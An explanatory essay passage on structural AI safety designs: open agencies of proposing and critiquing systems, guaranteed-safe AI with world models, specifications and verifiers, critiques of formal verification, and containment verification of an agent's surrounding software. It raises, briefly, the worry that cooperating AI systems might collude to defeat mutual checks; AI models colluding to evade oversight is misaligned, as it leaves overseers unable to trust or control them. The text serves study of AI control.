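Some researchers want to build checks into how AI systems make and carry out plans. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler proposes "open agencies" instead of a single opaque agent. Several AI systems would suggest plans, others would criticise and compare them, and people would choose among them. Further systems would then carry out limited tasks under supervision. For the power grid, one system might propose new lines while another searched for faults that would cause a blackout.

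Critics object that a system able to plan something very difficult may be as dangerous as the single agent it replaces, and that the systems might collude. Defenders reply that collusion is fragile if the systems are trained differently and rewarded for exposing one another's mistakes. Even without colluding, the systems could share a blind spot. Extra evaluators would then help no more than extra control channels help an aircraft when one fault affects them all. Drexler accepts that preventing catastrophe may take "a degree of human coordination that is difficult to achieve".

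davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, outlined a more mathematical version, which he later replaced with a research programme called Safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British government research agency. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes the wider family of approaches. Each has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
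- a *safety specification*, which states what must or must not happen
- a *verifier*, which provides a proof or a similar guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the world model

Somebody still has to validate the world model, because such a guarantee could mislead if the model is wrong. In the shelf bracket example, if the wall is rigid in the world model, the verifier will correctly prove that the sag is within the 3 mm limit, although the real bracket sags 4 mm.

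Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintained a widely used program for testing software, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that formal verification moves the problem instead of solving it, because its supporters must still show that the world model matches reality well enough. One proposal would require DNA-synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans, but Hatfield-Dodds replies that biologists don't know enough to write the necessary model and may be centuries away from it. Hatfield-Dodds also considers large neural networks far too big for today's proof tools, and points out that someone can turn a planning tool into an agent by running it in a loop.

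Supporters answer that the world model does not have to be complete. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the necessary detail depends on the specification and the use, and the model should exaggerate dangers where it can't be exact. A cautious model of the bracket might allow the wall and back plate to add up to 2 mm to the predicted sag of 2.5 mm. The verifier could then guarantee only that the sag would not exceed 4.5 mm, and would reject the design. This works if somebody realises that the wall and plate might give. A model can also be too cautious. If it allowed every device on a grid to fail at once, the verifier would reject every possible grid.

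The approach looks most practical where people know the equations and can put limits on what they don't know. Albustami and Taha's method for power grids does something similar on a small scale. It uses ranges for uncertain settings and gives no verdict if the ranges are too wide. For a pension reform, nobody knows how to give a range for how people will behave that is both reliable and narrow enough to be useful.

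Progress has been faster on proofs than on world models. AI systems can now write very long proofs that a computer can check, as with the Riemann hypothesis, so writing them is becoming less of an obstacle. *Containment Verification* (2026) avoids the difficulty of analysing a neural network by proving properties of the software around an AI agent, assuming the AI might attempt any available action. Such a proof might guarantee that an agent never orders a protein from a laboratory without a person's approval, but that person would still have to judge whether the protein was safe to make.
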